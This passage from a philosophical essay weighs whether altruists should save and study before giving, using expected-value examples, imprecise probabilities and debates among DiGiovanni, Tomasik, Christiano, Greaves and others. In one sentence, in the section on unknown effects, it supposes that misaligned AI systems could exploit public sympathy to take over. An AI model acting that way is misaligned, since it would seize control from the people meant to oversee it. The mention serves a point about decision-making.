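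Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference"), gives learning even more weight. A donor who expected to learn nothing would only have to compare the interest on her savings with the rate at which doing good becomes more expensive. Trammell thinks the prospect of learning should far outweigh that comparison, since altruists cannot yet forecast the long-run effects of their actions well. Griffes (2018), in *Doing good while clueless*, agrees that we are ignorant of these effects now, but he expects people to remain clueless about them to a meaningful extent for the foreseeable future, even if they try to learn more. He still favours building capacity, but for reasons that depend less on a breakthrough in understanding.

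Waiting also does not produce knowledge by itself. Christiano notes that if all altruists stopped giving, they would mostly stop learning too, because they learn from their current activities. One donor can wait and benefit from other people's research, but a whole movement cannot. He would therefore delay spending on proven health programmes while continuing to fund research and exploratory projects. In his view, the donor who spends months studying does better than if she only left the money in an account, and she might do better still by paying someone else to study.

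### What research is worth

Successors can do better than the donor without understanding the next thousand years, as long as they have evidence good enough to improve some of her decisions. A small example shows how good that evidence must be.

Suppose a donor is considering an intervention that is equally likely to turn out to be worth +10 or −8, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, so if she has to decide today, she should act.

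Suppose she can first run a study that is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the intervention is good or bad. A favourable result raises the probability that the intervention is good to 0.7, and its expected value to 4.6. An unfavourable result lowers the probability to 0.3 and the expected value to −2.6, so she does nothing and gets 0. The two results are equally likely. Studying first is therefore worth 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.3, a gain of 1.3 over acting now.

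In general, with V(a) for the value of action a and e for the evidence:

Acting now = max over a of E[V(a)]

Learning first = E over e of (max over a of E[V(a) | e])

If the donor acts now, she has to choose the single action with the highest expected value. If she learns first, she can choose the best action for each possible result. The expected value of learning first is never lower, because she can still take the action she would have chosen without the evidence, and its value averaged over the possible results is the same as its expected value today. The proof assumes that collecting the evidence uses none of her resources, that her options stay the same while she collects it, and that she has a single probability function. The result may not hold if she has a set of probability functions instead.

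The study benefits her only if its result changes her decision. If the study is right with probability r, the intervention's expected value after an unfavourable result is 10 − 18r, which is negative only when r is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). Below that, she would go ahead whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing to her.

| Accuracy of the study | Value of studying first | Gain over acting now |
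| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 |

It is hard to know whether research on the far future reaches even 60 per cent accuracy, because researchers cannot check their predictions against the outcome as weather forecasters do. Someone who studies how bednets will affect the year 3000 will never learn what happened, so nobody can tell whether such studies are right 70 per cent of the time or 52 per cent.

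The threshold falls if acting now looks less attractive. If the intervention were equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, acting now would be worth 0, and any accuracy above one half would produce some gain. This may be why research seems such an obvious choice to people who feel they have no idea what to do. But a clueless donor has not judged the good and bad outcomes to be equally likely, so she cannot assume that acting now is worth 0 and calculate the gain from there.

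### Keeping options open

If a donor has already spent the money on bednets, a successor who learns that they were the wrong choice cannot redirect it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wild land. People who leave a wilderness alone can still develop it later, but they cannot restore it once they have built on it. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, the expected benefits of building now must exceed those of preservation by some margin, even if they are indifferent to risk.

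David Kreps, another economist, gave a general account of flexibility in 1979. In his model, a person chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. Someone who does not know what she will feel like eating may strictly prefer a menu with both chicken and fish to a menu with only one. Kreps proved that a person whose preferences over menus meet certain conditions behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each, and added up the values of those items. The donor is uncertain about the world rather than her tastes, but the structure is the same. Her $10,000 lets her choose later among many options, while a shipment of bednets leaves her only one.

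Reversible choices have option value, and waiting is only one of them. Suppose the intervention in the research example runs for ten years, contributing +1 a year if it is good and −0.8 a year if it is bad, and the study takes the first year.

| Plan | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Start now, with no way to stop | 1 |
| Wait for the study, then start if the result is favourable | 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07 |
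| Start now, and stop if the result is unfavourable | 0.1 + 2.07 = 2.17 |

Waiting is far better than committing for ten years, but slightly worse than starting and being able to stop. Griffes therefore recommends pursuing many ideas about how to do good at once, as long as each approach remains reversible. A reader of his essay commented that delay makes sense only to the extent that it resolves some cluelessness, and that acting is sometimes the best way to gather information.

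How much this helps the donor depends on what counts as reversing a choice. Saving for a year preserves her ability to spend, so she can still buy bednets later. But she cannot undo whatever her investment did to the economy in the meantime. As Greaves argued, even a few seconds' delay can change who is born, and nobody can undo that either.

### Means that need no particular story

Most proposals for improving the far future depend on a chain of claims. In *Beware brittle arguments*, Christiano (2013) distrusts arguments that fail if any one of several propositions is false. An argument with five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to be right, has only about a one-in-three chance of holding. Christiano considers the general case for economic progress or better information much more robust, because it applies even if one's model of the future is badly wrong.

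A year later, in *We can probably influence the far future*, Christiano (2014) built on this to argue that altruists do not yet need to identify a way of helping the far future. If there is a good chance that they will someday have an opportunity for predictable long-term influence, they can invest and build other capacity until it arrives, then use what they have built to affect the far future. He thinks such an opportunity is reasonably likely because technology will keep changing and bring new dangers. His main example is the development of machine intelligence.

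This avoids the donor's problem, since she does not need to say when the opportunity will come or what it will be. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) can also use this approach in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every near-best option overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They count research and saving among the options open to longtermists. A sceptic who doubts every direct attempt to improve the far future must therefore also explain why preparing for a later attempt would be pointless.

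Griffes explains the same appeal with a spacecraft whose crew want to settle in another star system but have no complete map and do not know which system will suit them. They will do better if they have a clear idea of what they are looking for (intent), can agree on where to go (coordination), can recognise a promising system or a threat (wisdom), have a powerful enough ship (capability) and can see obstacles in time (predictive power). Griffes calls the combination of these five attributes "steering capacity". He would give priority to moral research, better government, forecasting, reducing existential risk and increasing the number of capable people with good intentions. The lives saved this year would not be enough to justify distributing bednets, which would have to improve civilisation's ability to steer, for example by making societies more stable.

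Buhler (2025) points out in *Quick takeaways from Griffes' Doing good while clueless* that this case assumes the five attributes predictably improve the long-term future. Other people who favour building capacity do not accept all five. Tomasik leaves economic growth and technology off his list of robustly good things because he cannot tell whether their benefits outpace the risks they accelerate. Bostrom finds it very difficult to determine whether economic growth is good or bad on balance, and would like computer hardware to improve more slowly. Griffes, Tomasik and Bostrom all favour wisdom and cooperation.

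Their agreement is awkward for a donor who wants a small footprint, because spreading wisdom and cooperation means influencing many people. She can save money quietly, but money is pure capability, the attribute they disagree about most. Tomasik would want to know how wise its future owners will be before he called more money an improvement. Private study suits the donor better, provided she studies what is worth doing as well as how to get things done.

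### A formal statement

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* expresses the intuition behind the case as a question: if altruists could in principle stop being clueless about some class of strategies, why would they never be justified in taking the steps that would get them there? DiGiovanni, who formalised the argument to criticise it, gives the most exact answer to what would justify those steps.

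DiGiovanni evaluates strategies by their unawareness-inclusive expected value, which covers the possibilities a person has not thought of as well as those she has. With EV* for this quantity, his statement of the case has two parts:

u*(s) = EV*_q(s′(s))

EV*_p(s) ∝ E_p[u*(s)], for every p in P

Here s is what the donor does now, and s′(s) is what her successor will do as a result. P is the donor's representor, p is any probability function in P, and q represents the successor's beliefs. The donor's values apply throughout.

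The first line defines u*(s) as the value of the successor's choice, judged by the donor's values and the successor's better-informed beliefs. In the second line, the total value of the donor's strategy is proportional to the u* she expects. She uses her own beliefs to predict what the successor will do, but leaves it to the successor to judge how good the result is. Advocates add that she can reasonably estimate the right-hand side, and that it tends to be large and positive for capacity building.

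Suppose that under both a hopeful function and a gloomy one, the expected u* is 3 if the donor saves and 1 if she gives the money away. The constant of proportionality can differ between them, say 2 for the hopeful function and 0.1 for the gloomy one. Saving is then worth 6 and giving 2 under the hopeful function, while saving is worth 0.3 and giving 0.1 under the gloomy one. Saving is better under both, so it passes the maximality rule, even though the two estimates of its value differ by a factor of twenty.

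This argument depends almost entirely on proportionality, which assumes that the donor's choice matters only through its effect on what her successor achieves. If saving also has side effects worth −0.5 under the gloomy function, its total falls from 0.3 to −0.2, below the 0.1 for giving, and the two options become incomparable. The definition of u* also needs care, because a successor who is badly mistaken but very confident will rate her own choices highly too. The donor therefore needs a reason to think that q is better informed than the donor's own beliefs, and the passage of time does not guarantee that.

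### What the case assumes

In the research example, studying first was worth 2.3 and acting now was worth 1. As a rough guide, then, studying first could lose a little over half its value before acting now became the better choice.

- **Successors share the aim.** Suppose successors follow the donor's plan with probability c and otherwise do nothing. Studying first is then worth 2.3c, which beats acting now if c is above about 43 per cent. If successors with other aims would use her money to do 2 units of harm, c has to be above about 70 per cent. Tomasik considers this the biggest danger of punting to the future. He expects future people to be intelligent, but they may not care about what altruists care about today.
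- **Successors can still act.** The donor should act now if waiting destroys more than about 57 per cent of what the intervention could achieve. *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* asks how often governments or others will expropriate long-term investments, and when windows of opportunity will close. A lock-in event, which fixes the course of civilisation for a very long time, could close all of them at once.
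- **Little else changes.** Studying first is ahead by 1.3, so the donor has to be confident that saving and studying do not cause more than 1.3 units of harm in other ways, compared with acting now.

Christiano answers some worries about the second assumption. He does not expect future donors to run out of good problems to work on, since today's problems seem to him to matter more for the long run than those of 200 years ago. He takes more seriously the possibility that well-informed donors will multiply and fund the best projects first. But he told Stafforini that such a group cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If it controls 0.1 per cent of philanthropic spending and its share rises by 20 per cent a year, it will control all of it in about 40 years. He also thinks much of the group's apparent growth comes from all donors becoming more sophisticated together, which gives no individual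 donor a reason to hurry. These replies concern the supply of projects and do not help if a lock-in event comes first.

The third assumption is the hardest to check. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, part of a dispute in August 2026, argues against investing in AI to give more money away later, because the investment may accelerate the problem the donor hopes to solve. That objection applies to investing in AI, and she could invest in something else.

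Bostrom's talk contains an example that is harder to answer. He imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that her colleagues no longer have to type in every address. This takes almost no effort and saves everyone a little time. Bostrom thinks it is far from obvious that she has done any good, because the main effect of a slightly more efficient department might be to speed up the development of AI. The donor's savings and research are on about the same scale as the mailing list, so the same doubt applies to them.

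## The case that unknown side effects defeat it

DiGiovanni extends the doubt about Bostrom's mailing list to everything an altruist could do, including saving and studying. He argues that nobody can tell whether the large and poorly understood consequences of saving and studying are good or bad on balance, but he does not claim that they do harm.

### Three premises

DiGiovanni's 2026 statement of the argument concerns cases where a person prefers action A to action B because of an impartial comparison of their possible consequences. The argument has three premises.

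- **Normative.** To justify such a preference, the donor must expect, in a broad sense, that an idealised version of herself who could add up all the possible consequences would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that A follows a sensible rule of thumb.
- **Conceptual.** If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting the idealised value of A to be higher than that of B, lower or equal. She should then neither assign precise expected values nor force herself to make a best guess.
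- **Empirical.** Nobody understands the consequences of any two actions, across all of time and space, well enough to escape the conceptual premise.

So no impartial comparison of consequences justifies preferring any action to any other, including doing nothing. The donor can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

The normative premise does not require the donor to know what her idealised self would conclude. If she had exactly as much reason to think that this self would assign a value of x as a value of −x, for every x, she should expect zero. DiGiovanni also accepts that she has some reasons to save, but he denies that her reasons, taken together, favour saving.

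The empirical premise must not imply that people are clueless about everyday choices. A person eating a sandwich cannot list everything that might follow, yet she is not clueless about whether it will kill her. DiGiovanni points out that she understands sandwiches and stomachs fairly well, and that people have a long record of eating lunch safely. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how superintelligent machines will develop or how a civilisation spread across many planets will treat its members. He sees this as a difference of degree, and thinks options become incomparable once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. By that standard, she can choose the sandwich with confidence if she cares only about her own afternoon, but not if she cares about its effects on everyone who will ever live.

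### A set of expected values

To represent this predicament, DiGiovanni extends expected value to cover unawareness. The donor takes the hypotheses in her awareness set, plus the catch-all for the rest, and imagines several more specific versions of each, which he calls fine-grainings. They are rough stand-ins for possible worlds that she could never describe in full. She gives each version a value and works out the expected value under every distribution in her representor. The unawareness-inclusive expected value of a strategy s is the whole set of results:

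UEV(s) = { Σ p(w | s) × V(w), for every p in P }

Here w is a specific version of the future, V(w) is its value and P is the representor.

Suppose saving makes it one percentage point more likely that her successors will influence some new technology, and that the future is worth 0 if they don't. Their influence is worth +10 if they use it well and −10 if they use it badly. One distribution assigns probabilities of 0.8 to good use and 0.2 to bad use, which gives the influence an expected value of 6. Another reverses these probabilities, which gives −6. The expected value of this effect of saving therefore ranges from −0.06 to +0.06, even though she knows exactly how much saving raises the chance of influence.

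The result depends on which distributions she includes. A questioner in *AMA*, a question session that the EA Forum held with DiGiovanni in July 2026, asked whether the set should contain every distribution that the evidence does not rule out, or only those that some positive reason supports. DiGiovanni adopted neither standard. He would try to set probabilities the way someone who uses precise ones does, and include every distribution among which the choice seemed arbitrary. People who follow this method will disagree about which choices are arbitrary. A donor who finds fewer arbitrary will have a narrower set, and may be able to compare options that DiGiovanni cannot.

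### Outcome and implementation robustness

An altruist usually tries to improve the far future by changing some variable, such as the risk of war or the wealth of her successors. DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, distinguishes two conditions for success. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target variable in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it moves the variable in that direction without changing other variables in ways that outweigh the benefit.

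The donor who saves is targeting her successors' wealth. Outcome robustness fails if wealthier successors would make the future worse, perhaps by acting confidently on a mistake. Implementation robustness fails if the money never reaches them, or if saving it changes something more important. The money is likely to arrive, since most savings accounts still contain the money a year later. The dispute is about saving's other effects. These need not be zero, but she needs a reason to think that they are good on balance or smaller than the intended benefit.

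DiGiovanni gives an example of an intervention that mostly works as intended but whose value is still unclear. There are three possible permanent futures, one good, one middling and one bad. The intervention takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middling future, moving 10 to the good one and one to the bad one. The donor knows these figures and how the futures rank, but not how much they differ in value.

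Change in expected value = 0.10 × (good − middling) − 0.01 × (middling − bad)

| Good minus middling | Middling minus bad | Change in expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | +0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.005 |

The bottom row is DiGiovanni's case. The intervention is ten times as likely to improve the future as to worsen it, but the improvement would do only a twentieth as much good as the deterioration would do harm. If the donor's representor contains both the top and bottom rows, the intervention is incomparable with doing nothing.

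This problem remains even if a donor's influence is tiny, because dividing both shifts in probability by a million leaves the sign of every row unchanged. It would help her to show that, under every function she takes seriously, the gap between the good and middling futures is more than a tenth of the gap between the middling and bad ones. The example leaves open whether she can, but it does show that knowing her intervention will usually push in the right direction is not enough.

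### Power as a coarse variable

Advocates of high-footprint capacity building argue that the future should go better by your standards if more of the powerful people in it share your goals. They cite history and common sense, and think the claim holds however the details turn out.

DiGiovanni replies that "power for our values" is a very coarse variable. It includes access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armed forces, the capacity of ideas to spread, bargaining leverage and the willingness to use it, the ability to lock in values, and protection from existential catastrophe. An altruist who increases one of these may reduce another. For instance, a movement that recruits as widely as it can will spread its ideas, but a larger membership may find it harder to agree on what to bargain for.

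One of his examples is helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI. This might give liberal democratic values more influence, but the extra risk of building a system with the wrong aims could outweigh that gain. He also cites an attention hazard, which is that a movement warning the public how powerful AI could become may inspire some listeners to build it. He thinks spreading wisdom is no safer, because people whose aims conflict with the altruist's can become wiser too. He suspects that as wisdom and knowledge spread, the value of the future would rise over some stretches and fall over others.

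Perhaps successors could repair whatever damage the movement does on the way. This works only if the damage is still reversible when they learn how to fix it, and if people with the right values have gained the power to do so by then.

DiGiovanni's examples show that "more power" is a poor guide unless we specify what kind of power and who holds it. They do not show that the parts of power usually conflict, or that the losses are typically as large as the gains. Advocates of low-footprint capacity building can accept both points, since they recommend staying out of contests for power.

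### Side effects of saving and studying

DiGiovanni grants that saving and private research could help successors discover better interventions or carry them out more effectively. In *AMA* he attributed cluelessness mostly to the lack of a good enough theory, and allowed that more information, careful modelling or sufficiently advanced AI might one day supply one, though he thinks the bar is very high. But he argues that the donor has to judge the whole strategy by what she knows now, including its effects on everything besides her successors' knowledge and wealth.

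He offers two stories about what those effects might be. In one, a person saves money for future altruistic opportunities instead of spending it on herself. Others follow her example and save money they would otherwise have spent on a time-sensitive intervention. The intervention might have done a great deal of good, though nobody could have shown this in advance, and the chance to fund it passes.

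In the other story, a person spends some of her free time reflecting on whether any intervention is robust to unawareness, instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. This changes which strategies come to mind later, and she ends up attempting something worse than what she would have done by default.

DiGiovanni uses an example to explain why the lost intervention in the copying story counts even though nobody could justify it. Suppose Bob, who shares your values but not your beliefs, will fund a project unless your example persuades him to save. You think the project is worth +5 under a hopeful function and −5 under a gloomy one, and your saving is worth +1 apart from its effect on Bob. If he copies you, the total is 1 − 5 = −4 under the hopeful function and 1 + 5 = +6 under the gloomy one. You are therefore clueless about your own saving because you are clueless about his project.

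The donor can protect herself from this by telling nobody that she is saving, but secrecy doesn't help in the reflection story. Study benefits her only by changing what she later does, and it can do harm in the same way. DiGiovanni thinks people dismiss such worries as nitpicking because they give intended consequences special weight and imagine their future selves as perfectly coherent extensions of their present ones.

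He is right that research can mislead, but the research example already counts some of that harm. The study is right 70 per cent of the time, and the figure of 2.3 accounts for the 30 per cent when it is wrong. The reflection story adds a worry only if the donor trusts her research more than she should. If she follows a study that is no better than a coin toss, studying first is worth 0.5, while acting now is worth 1. If she is unsure whether her reflection is that unreliable, her range of values for studying has to include this possibility.

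The more serious objection is that effects on lock-in events may outweigh all the others. Most consequences of saving $10,000 fade or stay small, but a change in the odds of a lock-in event would affect everything that comes after it. Suppose the best and worst permanent futures differ by a billion of the units used in the research example. Shifting a probability of 1.3 in a billion from the best to the worst would cancel studying's 1.3-unit advantage over acting now. The donor's saving changes what her bank lends and what she buys, and her studying changes whom she talks to. She cannot measure whether all this shifts the odds by a billionth, or in which direction.

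However, high stakes can also increase the intended benefit, which could be far more than 1.3 units if her successors use the money to influence the same lock-in event. The size of the future therefore does not settle whether she should save. She has to compare the influence she intends her successors to have with the accidental influence of her saving. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can make this comparison. He argues that even people who aim directly at lock-in events cannot tell whether they would be locking in something worse, since nobody has experience of shaping the values of superintelligent agents. In his example of a decision at "crunch time", further thought gives her no reason to prefer the option she is considering, even without side effects or value drift.

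### The research example with a side effect

Uncertain side effects can undo the case for studying first in the research example. With the 70 per cent study, studying first was ahead of acting now by 1.3. Suppose that studying also has side effects on the wider world which, compared with those of acting now, are worth between −3 and +2, depending on the probability function. The lead of studying first then ranges from 1.3 − 3 = −1.7 to 1.3 + 2 = 3.3, so some probability functions favour studying first and others favour acting now. The two options are therefore incomparable under the maximality rule, and neither is the better choice.

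A more accurate study can restore the comparison.

| Accuracy of the study | Gain before side effects | Lead over acting now, with side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.3 | −1.7 to 3.3 |
| 80% | 2.2 | −0.8 to 4.2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 0.1 to 5.1 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 to 6 |

Studying first is better under every function if the study is more than about 89 per cent accurate, even though its side effects are as uncertain as before. Even the 70 per cent study would be better, by at least 0.3, if its side effects fell within a narrower range, between −1 and +2.

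The range has to describe the difference between the two options. Suppose studying and acting now would each have side effects worth −3 under the gloomy function and +2 under the hopeful one, because both depend on whether economic growth turns out to be good for the far future. The side effects then cancel, and studying leads by 1.3 under both functions. If the side effects moved in opposite directions instead, so that one option gained 2 wherever the other lost 3, the difference between them would run from −5 to +5. Listing frightening side effects of saving therefore doesn't defeat it unless the critic also explains why the alternative does not have much the same ones.

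Nobody has measured any of these quantities. DiGiovanni would say this supports his case, because a donor who cannot defend a range narrower than −3 to +2 should not assume one. Her advocates can reply that he has not defended a range that wide either. He thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to narrow the range, and two familiar arguments are meant to do that.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

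The simplest way to narrow the range is to reduce it to zero. If the donor has no idea whether the effects she has not thought of favour saving or giving, she might treat them as equal for both and leave them out of the comparison. William MacAskill, like Greaves, gives this answer for actions that change who is born, but the donor needs it to work for effects about which she has conflicting evidence.

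DiGiovanni argues that once we discover a new consideration, we can no longer assume that the unknown effects of an action cancel out. His example is a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds, meaning software that might be able to feel. She starts with that assumption about her campaign, then learns that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. This discovery may be a sign that there are more bad effects she hasn't found. Or the bad effects may have been the easiest to notice, and the rest may be better. She could still assume that the remaining effects cancel out only if these two arguments were exactly equally strong.

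This alone does not refute someone with precise probabilities. A person who picks up an unfamiliar coin may reasonably give heads a probability of one half. If she raises it after seeing three heads in a row, that does not mean her first figure was a mistake. Similarly, the campaigner could have started from a perfect balance and moved away from it when she learned something.

But neither she nor the donor is at the start, because altruists have already found many considerations through a process they hardly understand. DiGiovanni suggests that people eager to act will tend to think of hypotheses that favor acting, while people who fear blame will notice how it could backfire. Chance conversations and the interests of a movement's founders also affect which ideas come up. These influences also count against Tomasik's calculation for Andrew the blood donor, which assumed a random sample of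 considerations. The donor can't simply correct for the bias, because she has reasons to suspect bias in each direction and doesn't know how to weigh them.

A question posted in *AMA* on behalf of the AI model Claude made a sharper case for cancellation, using an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn holds biased coins, each with a grey side and a black side. For every coin with a chance x of landing grey, the urn contains another with a chance of 1 − x. Someone who draws a coin knows almost nothing about its bias, yet Joyce thinks she should give grey a probability of exactly one half. DiGiovanni agrees about the urn but denies that the catch-all, the set of undiscovered hypotheses, is like it, because a person can have general reasons to think that set is lopsided without being able to name two hypotheses in it that differ.

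That answer seems right, since somebody filled the urn with mirror images and nobody has arranged the consequences of saving that way. The follow-up question of whether such general reasons justify only a limited spread of values is harder for him. Suspicions about bias do show that the donor should not treat the unknown effects as exactly zero, but not whether the range runs from −3 to +2 or from −0.3 to +0.2. With the narrower range, studying first would still beat acting now by 1.0 to 1.5. So cancellation fails as a general principle, but its failure does not by itself make the two options incomparable.

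Tomasik rejects the assumption that unknown effects cancel out and instead looks for actions whose effects are broadly positive across a wide range of scenarios, as Buhler (2025) explains in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*.

### The altruist of 1800

To show that there are such actions, Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could have guessed that peace, reflection and wisdom were worth promoting, despite knowing almost nothing about the next two centuries. In the same essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he finds it plausible that all value systems will ultimately benefit from a more cooperative and reflective population. Strategies of this kind may work again if they worked in the past despite so much ignorance.

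DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but considers it weak, because past success tells us little about success under very different conditions. He thinks we can explain why peace and reflection improved human lives after 1800, since human welfare still depended mainly on social and economic forces acting on human biology, despite the surprises of those two centuries. The far future may depend instead on how superintelligent machines colonise space, or on acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the others will do.

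How good the record looks also depends on the standard used to judge it. Promoting philosophical reflection did well by the standard of human welfare over the following century or two, but modern philosophy was a disaster by the standard of saving immortal souls. DiGiovanni notes that the altruist's goal resembles human welfare in its subject matter and saving souls in the size of its stakes. Even the welfare record is disputable, because dictators reflected on utopian ideologies and stable societies developed factory farming.

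One could argue that if past success carries over even slightly, and nothing else favours one option over another, the donor should choose the option it supports. DiGiovanni replies that this treats incomparable options as if they were equal. Suppose the record of peace and reflection adds 0.5 to the value of studying first under every function. The lead then runs from −1.2 to 3.8, so the options remain incomparable.

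This is correct if the evidence adds a small bonus but leaves the range unchanged. But two centuries of broadly good side effects from broadly sensible strategies could also be a reason to drop the most pessimistic functions. If that raised the worst side effect from −3 to −1, studying would be better under all the remaining functions. Whether the evidence can do this depends on how much the far future resembles the past, which Tomasik and DiGiovanni disagree about. Either way, Tomasik's list did not include private saving.

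DiGiovanni also uses history to support his empirical premise, arguing that altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of an intervention, so they should expect to find more. Greaves and MacAskill discuss would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. A participant in *AMA* added the example of the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern warfare.

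Another participant doubted that the recent record is so bad. DiGiovanni's clearest example of a reversal was the advice to eat less beef. People who follow it may eat more chicken or fish instead, so far more animals suffer for the same amount of meat. The participant had read about this problem in something Tomasik wrote in 2007, and remembered hearing in 2015 that work on AI risk might backfire by attracting attention. The participant thought that people had known about these dangers but misjudged their size, and that altruists had found few wholly new considerations since about 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people had only a rough idea of how the dangers would come about, and that such cases still support his induction.

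In reply, he uses the same examples as evidence for a different conclusion. If altruists mostly misjudge dangers they have already heard of, better estimates might fix much of the problem, and research can provide those. Ben West takes a similar view in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026). When an argument about small animals overturns his estimate, West already has all the relevant facts but has not put them together. He therefore treats his estimates as the provisional results of a limited reasoner who has not finished calculating. If this view is right, the donor has more reason to expect that studying will improve her judgment, though she still does not know how far her present estimates are from those she would reach if she finished calculating.

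## Replies that keep comparison possible: best guesses and degrees

With side effects included, the donor's advantage from studying first rather than acting now ranged from −1.7 to 3.3, so the maximality rule ranked neither option above the other. Some critics think she should replace the range with a single best guess and act on that. Others accept the range but reject the rule, because they think a mostly positive range supports studying first to some degree.

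### Acting on one estimate

On the best-guess view, the donor should give every hypothesis a single probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Dickens asks only that she act as if she could state these probabilities after enough thought, not that she write them down. Lewis (2023) defends a version of this view in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He notes that Greaves called it the sceptical response and allowed that it might be correct, while Mogensen called it naive.

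In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that unawareness calls for no deep change to the method. A donor who has overlooked an important distinction might choose differently if someone pointed it out, but so might a donor who lacks an ordinary fact, and it is still rational to act on the evidence one has. Possibilities she has not thought of can go into the catch-all. She can also still compare the options she has thought of, even though there may be better ones that have never occurred to her.

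Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, but they answer that a probability can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against it. To rate AI safety below bednets, someone might have to believe that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove only 0.001 per cent of that risk. The spending would then save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination unreasonable as a set of precise beliefs. They also doubt that any reasonable representor contains it, though they are less sure of that.

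All three numbers concern how much good the spending does, whereas DiGiovanni worries that it might do harm. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think such work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. But in DiGiovanni's example of the three permanent futures, an intervention that was ten times as likely to help as to harm could still have a negative expected value.

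### The forecasting record

Lewis offers evidence that rough guesses can be useful. In December 2017 he put the chance that another EU member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019 at 10 per cent. He knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. No country scheduled one, and his Brier score, which measures squared error, was 0.02. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5. Across his forecasts, many of them on subjects he knew little about, Lewis scored about 0.23 and the median forecaster about 0.32.

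Because she also knew so little, a forecaster with imprecise probabilities might have included a probability function that put the chance of a referendum above one half. Under the maximality rule, she then could not have judged an even-odds bet against the referendum better than no bet. Lewis thinks she would have passed up easy money.

Unlike the donor, forecasters can usually start from a base rate, but Lewis thinks they still have to extrapolate beyond it. Someone who wondered in early 2019 whether Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could look up how often such staff leave. She still had to decide whether a rumour that he was on shaky ground should move her estimate from 10 per cent to 11 or to 67. Lewis thinks judgments about the far future involve the same kind of extrapolation.

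DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that good forecasters are calibrated about the far future, so the donor should also be imprecise about how much of their skill carries over. Dickens answers that nobody in 2025 had direct evidence that forecasters were calibrated about 2027 either. He is right that every use of past evidence involves extrapolation, but forecasters have extrapolated from one year to the next many times and scored the results, while nobody has ever scored a forecast of how a donation will affect the year 3000.

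A model by Trammell, which Lewis quotes, makes the disagreement more precise. In the model, a person's guesses about any hard question are no better than random for some period of thought, which might last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis thinks the forecasting record suggests that this period is short even for questions about the far future. But his two examples are questions that resolve within about a year, so they are weak evidence about the donor's question.

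Her guesses are worth using if they beat chance at all. Suppose a choice is worth either +100 or −100, and she guesses which correctly 51 per cent of the time. Acting on her guess has an expected value of 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2. Lewis's standard of proof is therefore the balance of probabilities, under which even a judgment she gives little weight should decide the choice if she has nothing else to go on. But if a bias in the hypotheses she thinks of makes her right only 49 per cent of the time, acting on her guess has an expected value of −2. She has no record of past guesses from which to learn whether she is right more than half the time.

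### Whether a precise number needs a reason

A critic on the EA Forum accused DiGiovanni of confusing two questions when he calls precise probabilities arbitrary. The critic argued that a person's evidence may support one probability above all others even if she has no procedure for finding it. DiGiovanni answered that he was not asking for a procedure. When he compares two precise probabilities in almost any real case, and counts every reason he has, including hunches he cannot put into words, his reasons on balance don't seem to favour either.

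Dickens thinks people can have good reasons that they cannot identify. Mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true before they know how to prove it, and nobody can fully explain how. However, mathematicians have grounds for trusting their hunches because proofs and counterexamples show which earlier ones were right, while the donor gets no such feedback on the far future.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another reply from 2026, compares cluelessness to radical scepticism. People who gave up every conclusion they could not prove to a determined doubter would have almost no beliefs left. DiGiovanni agrees that everyone has to take some things as basic, but denies that an overall impression of which action has the better total consequences is one of them. That seems logically right to me, because someone can trust her eyes without trusting her sense of how saving $10,000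 will affect the next million years.

Refusing to choose a number has drawbacks too. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga holds that perfect rationality requires precise degrees of belief. He allows that the same evidence may permit different people to hold different degrees of belief, as long as each is precise. He challenges defenders of imprecision to explain how people with imprecise beliefs should make decisions.

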